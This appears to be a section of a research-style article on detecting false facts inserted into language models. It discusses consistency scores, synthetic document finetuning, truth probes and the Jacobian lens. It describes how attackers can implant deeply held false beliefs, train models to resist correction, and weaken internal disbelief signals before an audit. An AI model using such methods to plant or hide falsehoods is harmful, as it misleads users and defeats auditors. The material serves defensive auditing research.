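| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 |

The score therefore predicts how easily a model will abandon a correct answer. The test used only true, unedited facts, so it doesn't show that the score can identify false insertions. Xu and colleagues also supplied correct answers for the neighbours. An auditor with a reference work that contains those answers can often look up the disputed fact there instead.

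The idea could still be useful for choosing which edits to look up first. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin but the model still places the tower beside the Seine, the edit has created a contradiction. Correcting an isolated error may instead remove one. A model that gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia may already place the country's parliament in Windhoek, so changing the capital to Windhoek makes the two answers consistent. An operator who has the weights from before and after an edit could check whether it made related answers more or less consistent.

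This would work poorly for facts that have changed. After a true edit naming Merz as German chancellor, the model may still give Scholz's party as the chancellor's party. Weight editors often fail to update related facts like this, so a true edit can cause the same kind of contradiction as a false one. Xu and colleagues excluded facts that change over time so that knowledge updating would not confound their results.

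An attacker can also create consistency. Xu and colleagues developed a training method that teaches a model to give the same answer whatever related or distracting text comes first. On 100 facts that the model hadn't known, the method raised average accuracy when such text came first to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that someone could use the method to protect false information against correction.

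### How deeply a model can hold a falsehood

An attacker with more resources than a ROME edit requires can train a model on many documents that all assume the false fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this method, which they call synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar texts, and the target model trains on them along with ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

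Slocum and colleagues studied when a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in its original training. They say a model believes a fact deeply if it uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally like genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared SDF with persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit.

Prompts made the model use the false facts, but it often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, although the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the facts were detailed stories that it had to insert one sentence at a time.

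Facts implanted with SDF were much harder to dislodge. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on Qwen3-32B. When that model's belief did change during reasoning, it usually moved towards the truth on blatant falsehoods but away from it on plausible ones.

Asking the model to report the change doesn't reveal whether the new fact is true either. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it might be. They also asked about recently learned true information. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, which had become prominent in their answers, but they did so about equally often whether the question was about false or true information.

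### What truth probes detect

A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts they had implanted with prompts or SDF, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It reflected what the edited model treats as true, which makes this failure especially serious for a defender.

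They then ran a stricter test that comes close to comparing corrections with lies. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The true implants matter because a probe can't succeed on them just by detecting the use of SDF.

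The results depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Detected |
| Technical and plausible at first sight | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Event before the end of training | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three out of five |
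| Event after the end of training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |

This is better evidence than the KETI benchmark provides that hidden states can carry information about falsity. But it covers only 20 false facts, and the auditor needs known true and false implants in the same model to train the probe. If the true facts already matched the model's answers before training, they were also easier to tell from false insertions than a correction that contradicted those answers would be.

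The probe may also respond to how strange a statement is. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and on how normal a statement seemed. Their synthetic documents also contained more words about surprise than ordinary web text. Such a probe might therefore classify a true but startling correction as false.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of disbelief while a model was answering. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates the hidden states of middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. A model trained with SDF on one false fact showed little sign of disbelief in that fact, but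 still showed signs of disbelief in other false facts.

The lens could give an operator a warning about a false statement in the prompt when the model's reply doesn't contain one. But training can remove that warning too. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each marked by a tag in the prompt. The model then accepted new false facts placed in the same tag, and the lens showed almost no disbelief in them. Even without the tag, false statements produced a weaker reaction than in the original model. Someone who republishes a model could therefore weaken the signal before an auditor looks for it. The paper reports only average readings, so it doesn't show how often an alarm about an individual claim would be right.

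### Evidence for four kinds of claim

The model's own knowledge helps in checking some claims much more than others, and detecting each kind of false edit below requires different evidence. The third column gives a true edit that a defence should allow.

| Kind of claim | False edit | True edit | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Vaccines contain microchips | Windhoek is the capital of Namibia | Related answers from an unedited model, checked against a reference work |
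| Obscure | Osteoblasts impede myelination | Cadwalader Evans sat in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives | Specialist sources or original records |
| Event after training | A losing candidate is Germany's chancellor | Friedrich Merz is Germany's chancellor | A dated report from a reliable source |
| Biased generalisation | The poor performer in maths is female | None for the same question | What the question itself says |

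If a claim contradicts basic knowledge, an auditor can start by asking the model to criticise it. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Other tests of false premises have also found that a model may not apply such knowledge unless asked. But a true correction can also contradict what a model has learned. Astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, and a model trained on older texts would have had good reason to dispute the change. The auditor therefore has to check any contradiction against a current reference work.

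Obscure claims are harder to audit because the model may know few of the neighbouring facts. Xu and colleagues warn that specialised knowledge can appear "unstructured" in a model simply because it is rare. A low NCB score could therefore mean that the claim is false or that the model's training data contained little about it. The wording doesn't help much either. "Osteoblasts impede myelination" sounds like a textbook sentence, though a specialist would know that osteoblasts build bone and myelin surrounds nerve fibres. For Evans's office, the legislature's own records would be better evidence than several websites that copied one another. If no independent source exists, an auditor can only report the claim as unconfirmed.

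A model can misjudge claims about events after its training. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events hadn't happened. The unedited model often favoured the false versions. An operator who used an outdated model to judge news would therefore tend to reject the most important corrections.

Dates can also separate whether an edit is true now from whether it was true when someone made it. From 6 May, a report of the Bundestag's vote shows that an operator should keep the edit naming Merz. If the operator's log shows that someone made the edit on 5 May, it was false at the time, and the operator has reason to ask why that person made it. The log can't show whether the editor meant to deceive or merely expected Merz to win. Counting stored pages on the day of the vote won't show whether the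 edit is true, since most of them will still name Scholz.

A reviewer can often identify a biased generalisation without outside evidence. In Chen and colleagues' example of the maths class, the edit changes the answer from "unknown" to "female". Nothing in the question supports that answer, and no later event could change that, so the reviewer can reject the edit immediately.

A classifier that reads the text has an advantage with biased edits, because the fault often lies in the wording. When Li and colleagues tested their BERT classifier with token probabilities on editors it hadn't seen, its average F1 score was 0.85 for bias but only 0.66 for misinformation. The method has a limit, though. Official statistics could confirm a claim about a population, such as "Most nurses in this country are women", but an edit that makes the model assume that a particular nurse is a woman is still unjustified.
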